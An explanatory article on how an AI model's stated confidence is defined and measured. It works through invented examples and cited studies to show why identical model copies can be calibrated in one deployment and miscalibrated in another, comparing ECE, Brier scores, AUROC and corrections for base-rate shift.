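# Judging an AI model's stated confidence when identical copies receive different inputs

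## What does a stated confidence claim, and when are two deployments the same model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. When it answers a question, it can also give a probability that the answer is correct, such as "80% sure". This probability is the model's stated confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct, about 60% of those it gives at 60%, and so on for every level it uses. It is overconfident if fewer answers are correct than its stated confidence implies, and underconfident if more are.

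A company that has trained a model usually runs many copies of it. One copy may answer questions from nurses while another answers questions from schoolchildren. Each place of use is a deployment, with its own users, documents and surroundings. Because identical copies can receive different questions, answers marked "80% sure" may be correct 80% of the time in one deployment and 55% of the time in another. Judging the stated confidence requires knowing what it means and when two deployments count as running the same model.

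### What "80% sure" claims

If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 20 of them will be wrong, so finding one error doesn't show that the 80% was false. A single counterexample can disprove a stated confidence only if it is 100% or 0%. Even a short run of errors proves little. The probability of three wrong answers in a row at 80% is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so a person who asks thousands of questions should expect to see this now and then. Ten in a row would be much stronger evidence against the 80%, since the probability is about one in ten million. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they often aren't. For example, the answers to ten questions about the same repealed law will probably be wrong together.

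So the claim is about a group of answers, but we can't tell which group from the number alone. It could be every answer the model has ever given at 80%, or only those on a particular test or in one hospital. The share of correct answers can differ between these groups, so the same "80%" can be accurate for one and inaccurate for another.

The number also applies to one particular answer. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish confidence in this sense from uncertainty, by which they mean how widely a model's belief is spread over all the possible answers. A model might put 40% on its answer and the other 60% on a single rival, or spread that 60% over thirty rivals. Its confidence is the same in both cases, but its uncertainty is greater in the second.

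### Three ways to get a number

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it. A second way is to read it from the probability the model gives each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. A third is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

Token probabilities are flawed evidence of a model's confidence, though they seem the most direct. Hu and colleagues explain that the rules for choosing the next token distort them, as does training on human ratings of replies. An answer's probability is also split among its possible wordings, and many companies don't release token probabilities anyway. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) instead asked each question ten times and measured the share of replies that gave the most common answer. They compared this share with the confidence the model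 stated when asked. For GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the stated confidence was better calibrated. On 1,000 trivia questions, its expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.024, against 0.078 for agreement among repeated answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the errors were 0.350 and 0.445. Stated confidence was again better calibrated but still a poor guide, even though the model and the way of asking were the same as on the trivia questions.

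A model's stated probability can also differ from the probabilities it samples from. Hu and colleagues describe work in which researchers told a model that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. When asked for the probability, the model answered 70%, but it drew its simulated tosses from probabilities that did not match. A stated confidence is therefore output like any other, and it need not match any quantity inside the model. Users see and act on this number, so its calibration matters most outside the laboratory.

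### How people read it

Users don't all take the number as a claim about frequency. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of confidence labels. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that was based on the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched interpretations during the interview.

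A sample of eight young people can't show how common each reading is, but the readings have to be tested differently. Take a reply that contains 20 statements and carries the label "85%". If 85% is the share of the reply that is accurate, one can test the label by checking whether 17 of the 20 statements are right. If it is the probability that the answer is correct, that one reply provides almost no evidence, and one needs to check many replies with the same label. One participant, asked to imagine a high-confidence answer that turned out wrong, said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." That reaction is natural if high confidence is a kind of guarantee, but too harsh if the label was 85%, since about one in seven such answers should be wrong.

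Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health or medical advice, and 77% said the same of legal matters. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they checked its answers. They more often looked things up online or read the sources.

In an experiment with 5,151 people, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots also indicated high or low confidence, shown in the numerical version as 85% or 30%. Participants who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw low confidence. This effect is small, but about as large as the effect of whether the answer was correct.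 Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to trust. Participants saw only one answer, so they could not treat 85% as a frequency. The experiment therefore measured first impressions and provides little evidence about what users would learn from a label over months.

### What has to match

Two deployments are identical if the same input, arriving at both, has the same chance of producing each possible reply. For that, several things have to match:

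- the weights, which are the numbers that training has fixed inside the model;
- the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation;
- the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the choice of each token;
- the tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, and the rules for using them;
- the serving software and the hardware under it, which can round the model's arithmetic differently or store its weights less precisely.

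Two deployments should count as the same model only if they share instructions as well as weights. When Tian and colleagues told GPT-4 to offer four guesses instead of one, with a probability for each, its expected calibration error on a set of science questions fell from 0.201 to 0.056, though its weights had not changed. If one hospital used the first prompt and another the second, we could not attribute a difference in their calibration to their patients.

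Identical copies can also give different replies. If the settings allow randomness, one copy may answer "Canberra, 90%" and the other "Sydney, 60%" to the same question. The copies are still identical in the sense that two fair dice are, because each has the same chance of producing any given result.

Everything that reaches the model from outside may differ between deployments: the questions, their wording, earlier turns of the conversation, uploaded files, and tool results. A deployment's input distribution is how often each kind of input occurs in it. Two copies with the same search engine can receive the same question and find different pages. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots, sorted 1,497 wrong answers about the news by cause. In 38.8% the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in another 32.7% it had answered from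 a page on a related but different matter. When a chatbot did find a correct source, it almost always gave the correct answer. So when a model searches, much of what determines whether its answer is right may come from outside the model.

Outside testers often can't confirm that two chatbot deployments meet the conditions for being the same model. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, spent months in 2026 using the companies' developer interfaces to ask several chatbots about false claims in circulation. It could not tell which versions people were using in the apps. OpenAI objected that this did not test the ordinary ChatGPT experience. Google said that the Gemini models in the trial were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them there. If the companies are right, the tested models and the public products were different deployments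 in the strict sense, and results from one may not carry over to the other.

The trial also caught answers changing over time. Several models accepted a fake picture of an aircraft window as real, then corrected themselves after Full Fact had published an article about it. The question was the same both times, but the web had changed, so a search could return different results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, with consistency over time as one of its five criteria. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, but there were clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases. Chance in the sampling or a different search result could change an answer from one day to the next without making the chatbot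 a different model. An unannounced update to the weights or instructions could also change the answer, and in that case it would be a different model.

### Different inputs, and different facts behind the same input

Identical copies can differ in reliability in two ways, and the distinction matters for almost any judgment of whether a copy's confidence is justified.

In one case, the copies receive different inputs, such as a question about a common illness and a question about a rare one. The copies compute different numbers as they process these questions, so their internal states differ. The model could therefore in principle state 90% confidence for the common illness and 50% for the rare one, though it may not actually do so.

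In the other case, the copies receive the same input but the facts behind it differ. England charges most adults for prescriptions, while Wales charges nobody. Suppose users in Leeds and Cardiff both type "Do adults pay for prescriptions?", with nothing in the input to show where they are. Both copies run the same computation and, if chance plays no part, reply "Yes, 90% sure". That answer is right for the user in Leeds but wrong for the user in Cardiff. No rule for turning inputs into confidence could separate the two, because it would give the same number for the same input. If 95% of the people who ask this live in England and the rest live in Wales, a stated confidence of 95% is calibrated for the whole group, even though the answer is always right in England and always wrong in Wales.

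Full Fact's October findings contain real errors of this type. Several chatbots gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Others presented outdated information as current, which is the same problem, because the correct answer to a question can change when policy does. The chatbots could have named the nation or date for which their answer held, or asked. If the operator adds the user's location to the input, the Leeds and Cardiff copies no longer receive the same input. "Input" therefore has to mean everything that reaches the model, including search results and any date or place the software supplies. Otherwise, copies that receive the same question but different locations would be treated as having the same input.

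### One model at 70%

A small invented example shows the case of different inputs in its barest form. A model states 70% confidence on every question. It gets 90% of easy questions right and 50% of hard ones. Its developer tests it on equal numbers of each, and then two organisations use identical copies. Nine in ten of the questions in deployment A are easy, and nine in ten of those in deployment B are hard. For every 100 questions the results are:

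| Where the model runs | Easy questions (correct) | Hard questions (correct) | Total correct | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test | 50 (45) | 50 (25) | 70 | 70% |
| Deployment A | 90 (81) | 10 (5) | 86 | 70% |
| Deployment B | 10 (9) | 90 (45) | 54 | 70% |

On the test, the stated confidence exactly matches the share of correct answers. The model is underconfident by 16 percentage points in A and overconfident by 16 in B. The model is the same in all three rows, and only the mix of questions changes. If the developer pools 100 answers from A with 100 from B, 140 of the 200 are correct, which is again 70%, so the combined record would not reveal the miscalibration in either deployment.

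## How is calibration measured, and what does each measure miss?

Pooling the answers from deployments A and B hid an error of 16 percentage points in each. Other ways of summarising a model's record lose other information, so the choice of measure can decide whether a copy looks reliable. All of them start from the definition of calibration, which takes the form of a condition. For every confidence c that the model states,

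P(correct | confidence = c) = c

*Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) defines calibration on a distribution D, which fixes how often each input occurs and how often each outcome goes with it. Without D, the outcome's frequency at a given stated confidence has no definite value. For the model that always states 70%, that frequency is 0.70 on the developer's test, 0.86 in A and 0.54 in B.

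A tester has to estimate this probability from answers that someone has marked correct or incorrect, because nobody can observe it directly in the model.

### Curves, ratios and slopes

The reliability diagram is the most informative display. It plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. In the example, each deployment has one point at 70% stated confidence, with 86% of answers correct for A and 54% for B. The diagram shows the size and direction of each calibration error and the confidence level at which it occurs. But a point based on five answers looks the same as one based on five thousand unless the chart also shows the number of answers per point.

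Medical statisticians often start with a cruder measure, the ratio of observed to expected events, where the expected number is the sum of the stated probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) include it among the 32 measures they review in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. If the event is a correct answer, A has a ratio of 86/70, or 1.23, and B has 54/70, or 0.77. A ratio above 1 means that stated confidence was too low overall, and a ratio below 1 means that it was too high, but errors at different confidence levels can cancel. A model that states 100% on half its answers and 40% on the rest, and gets 70% right in both halves, has a perfect ratio of 1.

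The calibration slope picks up that kind of error. To find it, a statistician fits the equation

log-odds of being correct = a + b × log-odds of the stated confidence

where the odds are the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong. The slope b should be 1. As Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain, a slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they are too moderate. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, answers at 90% confidence are correct 75% of the time and answers at 10% are correct 25% of the time. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is held at 1, and it measures general over- or underconfidence. It is +0.97 for A and −0.69 for B, where the positive sign indicates underconfidence. Neither deployment has a slope, because a line needs at least two levels of confidence and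 this model uses only one.

An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 don't guarantee that the whole curve follows the diagonal, so Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues rank calibration in four levels. The first requires the mean to be right, and the second requires the intercept and slope to be right. The third is the condition given above, that the share of correct predictions matches every stated probability. The fourth, which they call "utopic", requires that match for every possible combination of inputs. The 70% model meets the third level on the developer's test but fails the fourth, because it is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. This failure does no harm on the test because it has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, which average out to 70%.

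### Expected calibration error

Research on language models mostly uses a single number, the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A has one bin with a gap of |0.86 − 0.70|, so its ECE is 0.16. B's gap is |0.54 − 0.70|, so its ECE is also 0.16. Taking the absolute value hides that A is underconfident and B is overconfident. People using A may waste time checking answers that are more reliable than the label suggests, while people using B may act on answers that are right only 54% of the time. Reporting the signed gap at each confidence level would distinguish A from B with no extra effort.

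ECE is also a poor measure of whether confidence is informative. A model can achieve an almost perfect ECE by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested this with a widely used image classifier that was right on 85.14% of its test images. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 images, then used that estimate as its confidence in every answer on 40,000 others. The ECE fell from 9.42 percentage points to 0.18, while temperature scaling, a standard way of correcting confidence, only reduced it to 2.59. The answers hadn't changed, so accuracy was the same, and a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE would have presented the trick as the best method. Chidambaram and Ge found that several influential papers reported only those two measures or focused mostly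 on them.

A constant label is almost useless to a user. It is the same on an answer that is certainly right and on one that is probably wrong, so it can't help anyone decide which to check. Weather forecasters knew about this problem before language models existed. Bröcker (2008) remarks in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. A constant label can also stop being calibrated when the mix of questions changes, as the 70% label does in the running example.

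A misleadingly low ECE can arise without anyone intending it. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that uniformly high confidence can produce one when accuracy is high. A model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer and is right 96% of the time has an ECE of 0.01, whether or not it can tell which answers are wrong.

### Small samples and the choice of bins

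Chance alone usually gives even a perfectly calibrated model a positive expected calibration error (ECE). If such a model gives 20 answers at 80% confidence, it will get 16 right on average, but exactly 16 only about 22% of the time. Any other result leaves a gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE ignores the sign of the gap, so a surplus in one sample doesn't offset a shortfall in the next. The expected gap is about 7 percentage points with 20 answers, 2.3 with 200 and 0.7 with 2,000. It is approximately 0.8 × √(c(1 − c)/n), where c is the stated confidence and n is the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

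Using finer bins raises the expected ECE again. If a tester splits 200 answers with confidence close to 80% into ten bins of 20, the expected ECE returns to about 7 points. Wide bins, by contrast, can hide miscalibration. Suppose half the answers in a bin carry 71% confidence and are right 79% of the time, while the other half carry 79% confidence and are right 71% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%, so the bin shows no gap, although the confidence in each half is off by 8 points.

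In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias in expected calibration error (ECE) by drawing samples from simulated models whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which appeared to have large errors when measured with the usual 15 equal-width bins and samples of 200. The estimates improved when each bin held an equal number of answers, when an estimate of the bias was subtracted, or when they used as many bins as possible while accuracy still rose from each bin to the next. Developers use ECE to choose among methods of correcting confidence. In ten test cases, choosing by the usual ECE identified the best of three methods three times, while choosing by the version that requires rising accuracy identified it seven times.

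The bias in ECE depends on accuracy as well as on the number of answers. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) derived this for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, showing that the bias shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Ordinary ECE behaves similarly in the example. Suppose an engineer corrected the labels so that the copy in A always stated 86% and the copy in B always stated 54%. Both would be perfectly calibrated, but B, which gets harder questions, would tend to look worse by chance alone: with 100 checked answers from each, the expected ECE would be about 2.8 points in A and 4.0 in B.

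A tester can remove the false error by using separate answers to find a gap and to measure it. For example, they might use half of the checked answers to judge whether the model is over- or underconfident when it states 80% confidence, then measure the gap in that direction on the other half. If the model is calibrated, the chosen direction is arbitrary and the measured gaps average zero. If it isn't, choosing the wrong direction can only make the estimate too low. *V-ECE* (2026) develops an estimator on this principle that needs to learn only the direction of the error from the first half. It therefore tends to underestimate calibration error, whereas the usual ECE overestimates it for well-calibrated models.

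Others replace bins with smoothing, which compares each answer with a weighted average of its neighbours in confidence. This can help in the running example. Suppose the model states 70.1% on easy questions and 69.9% on hard ones, instead of 70% on both. No user would notice, but if a tester groups answers by their exact confidence, the ECE on the developer's test jumps from 0 to 0.199, because the easy and hard questions now fall into separate groups. A smoothed measure stays near zero because both kinds of answer fall in the same neighbourhood. However, as *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) notes, the tester must now choose a bandwidth, the width of the neighbourhood, instead of choosing bins. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixed the bandwidth at 0.05 to make its results comparable with earlier ones that used bins 5 points wide. Studies that report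 "ECE" may differ in these choices, and their figures are comparable only if the choices match.

### Scores for single answers

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It requires no grouping, and a lower score is better. An answer at 70% confidence scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it is correct and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is wrong. The average is 0.86 × 0.09 + 0.14 × 0.49 = 0.146 in A and 0.54 × 0.09 + 0.46 × 0.49 = 0.274 in B.

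Statisticians favour this score because it is strictly proper, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score and stating anything else gives a worse one. If an answer has probability q of being correct and the model states p, the expected cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model's stated confidence affects only the (p − q)² term of the expected Brier score. That term is smallest when p = q, meaning the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is correct. For an answer that is 60% likely to be correct, the expected score (lower is better) is 0.24 if the model states 60%, 0.33 if it states 90% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

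Some reasonable-looking scores don't reward honest confidence. One example is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, left unsquared. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% confidence gives an average score of 0.48, while stating 100% gives 0.40, and lower is better. Training a model to minimise this score would therefore train it to exaggerate.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, which averages 0.475 in A and 0.746 in B. It differs from the Brier score mainly on extreme mistakes. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%, while the Brier penalty is almost 1 for both. At 100% confidence the logarithmic penalty is infinite, so one such wrong answer among a million makes the whole average infinite. Chidambaram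 and Ge encountered this problem with two common methods of correcting confidence, which sometimes gave zero probability to the true category. If a model can state "100%", testers have to either cap its confidence just below that or use the Brier score.

Both scores penalize a model for always stating its average accuracy. When Chidambaram and Ge applied this method to the image classifier, the logarithmic score more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45, and the Brier score rose from 0.227 to 0.275, while the ECE fell almost to zero.

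### What the Brier score is made of

A Brier score of 0.274 could come from bad labels or from hard questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to tell these apart, by splitting the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share correct at that confidence level, so zero is best, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share correct at each confidence level and the share correct overall, so it is high when the chance of being right differs widely between confidence levels. Uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the overall share correct. It depends only on the outcomes and is largest when half the answers are right.

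Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains each part more intuitively, as a score or a difference between two scores. Uncertainty is the score the model would get by always stating the overall share correct. Resolution is how much it would improve on that score by using its own labels with each one corrected, and reliability is how much it loses by leaving them uncorrected. The same subtraction works for other scores, including the logarithmic one. The three parts don't add up exactly to the total score if the tester has put different confidences into one bin.

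The table shows the split for the 70% model and for a hypothetical second model that states 90% confidence on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. Both models give the same answers, so only their stated confidence differs.

| Labels | Where | Share correct | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | Developer's test | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
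| Always 70% | A | 86% | 0.16 | 0.026 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.146 |
| Always 70% | B | 54% | 0.16 | 0.026 | 0 | 0.248 | 0.274 |
| 90% or 50% | Developer's test | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.170 |
| 90% or 50% | A | 86% | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.120 | 0.106 |
| 90% or 50% | B | 54% | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.248 | 0.234 |

The 70% model's Brier scores in A and B differ only in the uncertainty column. Its labels are equally far off in both places, and it scores worse in B because the questions there are harder. The rival is perfectly calibrated everywhere, yet its score of 0.234 in B is much worse than the 0.146 that the badly calibrated 70% model gets in A. Anyone who ranked the deployments by Brier score would therefore trust the 70% model's labels in A over the rival's in B, even though the rival is better calibrated.

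Doctors make this mistake with risk predictions, according to *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025). Stating a risk 10 points too high worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01. If the true risk rises from 10% to 20%, the expected score worsens by 0.07 even when the prediction matches the true risk in both cases. In one of Hoessly's simulations, perfect predictions had a median score of 0.168. In another, with different patients, predictions that were all 10 points too high had a median score of 0.064. Hoessly concludes that Brier scores are comparable only within the same population. Two deployments with different users are different populations, so their raw Brier scores shouldn't be used to compare their calibration.

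The split also separates the problems an engineer can correct from those that require a better model. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert observe that statistical correction can always fix reliability but can't improve resolution. In B, relabelling every 70% as 54% would lower the Brier score from 0.274 to 0.248. Lowering it to 0.234 would require a model that could tell easy questions from hard ones.

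### Discrimination

Discrimination is the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, and it is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. For every possible confidence cut-off, the curve shows the share of correct answers and the share of wrong answers that lie above it. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. The 70% model always scores 0.5 because it gives every answer the same confidence.

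AUROC does not measure the level of confidence. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues note that dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, though even the patients at highest risk would then appear safe. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a milder case with real models, in which two British models of heart risk were compared on 2 million patients. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but the second model overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the first.

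The opposite failure, good calibration with poor ranking, occurs in language models. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven open models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages, taking confidence from token probabilities. The average AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Starting with its most confident answers, a model could answer 7.6% of the African-language questions without exceeding its English error rate. Correcting the confidence separately for each language cut the ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but it did not increase that share because the order of the answers stayed the same.

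AUROC, too, depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. The rival model from the table, with its 90% and 50% labels, has an AUROC of 0.74 on the developer's test, 0.65 in A and 0.57 in B, even though it assigns confidence by the same rule in all three places. When nearly all the questions are of one kind, there are fewer pairs of easy and hard questions to tell apart. Grimbly found something similar within English, where AUROC fell to 0.54 on the hardest tenth of the questions.

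### Comparing calibration when accuracy differs

Accuracy affects nearly every measure in this section, which makes it hard to compare calibration between models. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) argues that many published comparisons mistake accuracy for calibration. If a model states the same confidence q on everything and has accuracy a, its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). When q is above 0.5, higher accuracy gives a lower, and therefore better, score even if the model assigns confidence in the same way. ECE also improves with accuracy as long as the model is overconfident. Across 40 comparisons of a stronger and a weaker model, larger advantages in accuracy tended to go with larger advantages in ECE (the correlation was −0.67, negative because lower ECE is better).

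Their remedy, called ACE for accuracy-controlled evaluation, compares two models in three ways:

- on only those questions that both models got right or both got wrong;
- on all questions, but with one model's correct and wrong answers reweighted until its accuracy equals the other's;
- on a shared pool of answers from both models, with each model stating how likely every answer is to be correct.

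All three methods agreed with the ordinary ECE about which model was better calibrated in only 28.3% of 120 comparisons. In the rest, at least one method reversed the ranking. With three methods, some reversals will happen by chance, especially between models that are nearly tied. Yang and colleagues checked for this by redrawing their samples. The typical reversal, counting Brier scores as well as ECE, held in 92% of the redraws, so most are probably real, but a good many are uncertain. Reversals were much more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than 10 points. The researchers tested only open models, and they recommend reporting the reweighted comparison alongside the ordinary one.

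Yang and colleagues compare different models, so applying their argument to one model in two deployments is an inference. The algebra supports it, because with q = 0.7 their formula gives 0.146 at an accuracy of 86% and 0.274 at 54%, which are the scores of A and B. The formula is the same whether the two accuracies come from two models or from one model answering two sets of questions. Grimbly's results come closest to testing this, because each model faced two sets of inputs. Across all questions, ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy fell to the level of the African languages, ECE was 0.09 lower in the African languages. The inputs were translated exam questions rather than deployments, but the results show that accuracy can confound the comparison within one model.

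The remedy doesn't apply to deployments as well as the diagnosis does. Two deployments normally have no questions in common, so only reweighting is possible. Reweighting the 70% model's results lowers A's accuracy from 86% to 54% and gives A and B identical scores. This correctly shows that the two copies assign confidence in the same way. But it also makes A look overconfident when it is underconfident on the questions its users ask, so the reweighted score isn't useful to them.

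Reweighting gives a misleading result for the rival model, which is perfectly calibrated in both deployments. If a tester reweights its answers in A to match B's accuracy, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.28. The method assumes that a fall in accuracy would not change the spread of confidence among correct answers or among wrong ones. But this model lowers its confidence when the questions get harder, so 81 of its 86 correct answers in A carry the 90% label, compared with only 9 of 54 in B. The adjustment would therefore penalise a model for the behaviour that keeps it calibrated. Controlling for accuracy makes sense when comparing models on the same questions, but stated confidence is supposed to reflect differences in accuracy between deployments. The comparison that matters to users is the unadjusted one between the confidence a copy states and how often it is right where they use it.

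## Why can the same model be calibrated in one deployment and not in another?

A model's accuracy at a given confidence depends on which inputs receive that confidence, and each deployment supplies its own inputs. Suppose the model always assigns the same confidence to the same input. Let r(x) be the chance that its answer to input x is correct, and let w(x) be the share of the deployment's inputs that are x. Then, among all answers at confidence c,

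P(correct | confidence = c) = Σ w(x) r(x) / Σ w(x)

where both sums cover only the inputs to which the model assigns confidence c. The result is a weighted average of the chances r(x), and the deployment determines the weights. For the model that always states 70%, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 in A, where nine in ten questions are easy, and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54 in B, where nine in ten are hard.

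The accuracy of answers given at 70% confidence is a weighted average, so it can fall anywhere from 50% to 90% depending on the mix of inputs, and it equals 70% only when the mix is equal. To stay calibrated under every mix, a model would need r(x) = c for every input x that gets confidence c. If this failed for even one input, the model would be miscalibrated in a deployment that received only that input. This condition is the "utopic" fourth level of calibration from the previous section. Ordinary calibration is much weaker, because it only requires r(x) to average c over the inputs that get confidence c, on one distribution.

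Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) note in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* that calibration is usually lost when the distribution changes. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) prove that good calibration on a whole distribution does not guarantee good calibration on its parts. Their proof considers only the answers that turned out wrong. Accuracy on those answers is zero, so any confidence above zero is too high. One can object that even a model that always stated its true chance of being right would fail this test, because the answers were chosen for being wrong. Deployments A and B are a fairer test because they differ in the kind of question, which anyone can see before the model answers.

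Either the weights w(x) or the chances r(x) in the equation can differ between deployments. *Shift Happens* (2021) sets out the usual classification. Covariate shift changes only the weights, while concept shift changes the chances. In base-rate shift, the outcome, such as a disease, becomes more or less common, which changes the weights and chances together in a predictable way.

### A different mix of questions

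Deployments A and B are a pure case of covariate shift, since only the proportions of easy and hard questions differ.

Papers disagree somewhat about whether covariate shift should do any harm. Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, write that predictions should carry over to the new setting without correction, because the relationship between inputs and outcomes is the same. That holds for a model that states the right chance for each input, but the 70% model is off by 16 points in both deployments. *Shift Happens* notes that a model that falls short of the best possible one can still do worse under covariate shift.

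The rival model from the previous section states 90% confidence on easy questions and 50% on hard ones. It would stay calibrated under any mix of the two, because the mix changes how many questions get each confidence level but not how often the model is right at that level.

This protection covers only the distinctions that the model's confidence reflects. Suppose half the easy questions are arithmetic, where the model gets 98% right, and half are geography, where it gets 82% right. The 90% label is accurate on average, but it is 8 points too high in a deployment where all the easy questions are about geography. Dividing the questions more finely would fix this case, but the same problem would remain within the smaller groups.

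A deployment may also receive inputs that the developer's test didn't contain. If a fifth of the model's answers at 70% confidence are to such inputs, and it gets 70% of the others right, its accuracy at that confidence could be anywhere from 56% to 76%. The test provides no evidence about where in that range it lies.

### A rarer disease

Base-rate shift is easiest to see in medicine. Suppose a model states each patient's risk of having a disease, and its 50% estimates are accurate in a hospital where 20% of patients have it. Of 1,000 patients there, 200 have the disease and 800 don't. Suppose also that the symptoms that lead the model to state 50% occur in 40% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. Then 80 patients with the disease and 80 without it have those symptoms, so half of the patients given a 50% risk have the disease.

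If the same model is used in a clinic where only 5% of patients have the disease, 50 of every 1,000 patients have it and 950 don't. The same symptoms then occur in 20 patients with the disease and 95 without it, so the true risk for a patient with these symptoms is 20/115, or about 17%. The disease causes the same symptoms as before, but more people without the disease have them too.

One can correct the stated risk without knowing how common the symptoms are. If p is the share of patients with the disease where the model was calibrated and q is the share in the new place, then

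corrected odds = stated odds × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

A stated 50% has odds of 1. Multiplying by 0.0526/0.25, or 0.21, gives odds of 0.21, which is a probability of 17%. The same multiplier applies to every patient, so a stated 10% becomes 2%, 90% becomes 65% and 99% becomes 95%. The correction is small for nearly certain predictions, which fits the remark in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that it may matter little when the two groups of patients are easy to tell apart.

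Better training in the first hospital would not remove the need for this correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible rule for the original population needs adjusting when the base rate changes. Under covariate shift, by contrast, a model that states the right chance for every input stays calibrated.

Base-rate shift also has recognisable effects on calibration and AUROC. Multiplying the odds by 0.21 subtracts 1.56 from the log-odds, so a model that was calibrated before the shift will have a calibration intercept of −1.56 and a slope of 1. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) explains that the AUROC doesn't change. Patients with the disease look the same as before, and so do those without it, so the model ranks patients with the disease above those without it as often as it did.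 If the AUROC changes by more than chance would explain, something besides the base rate must have changed.

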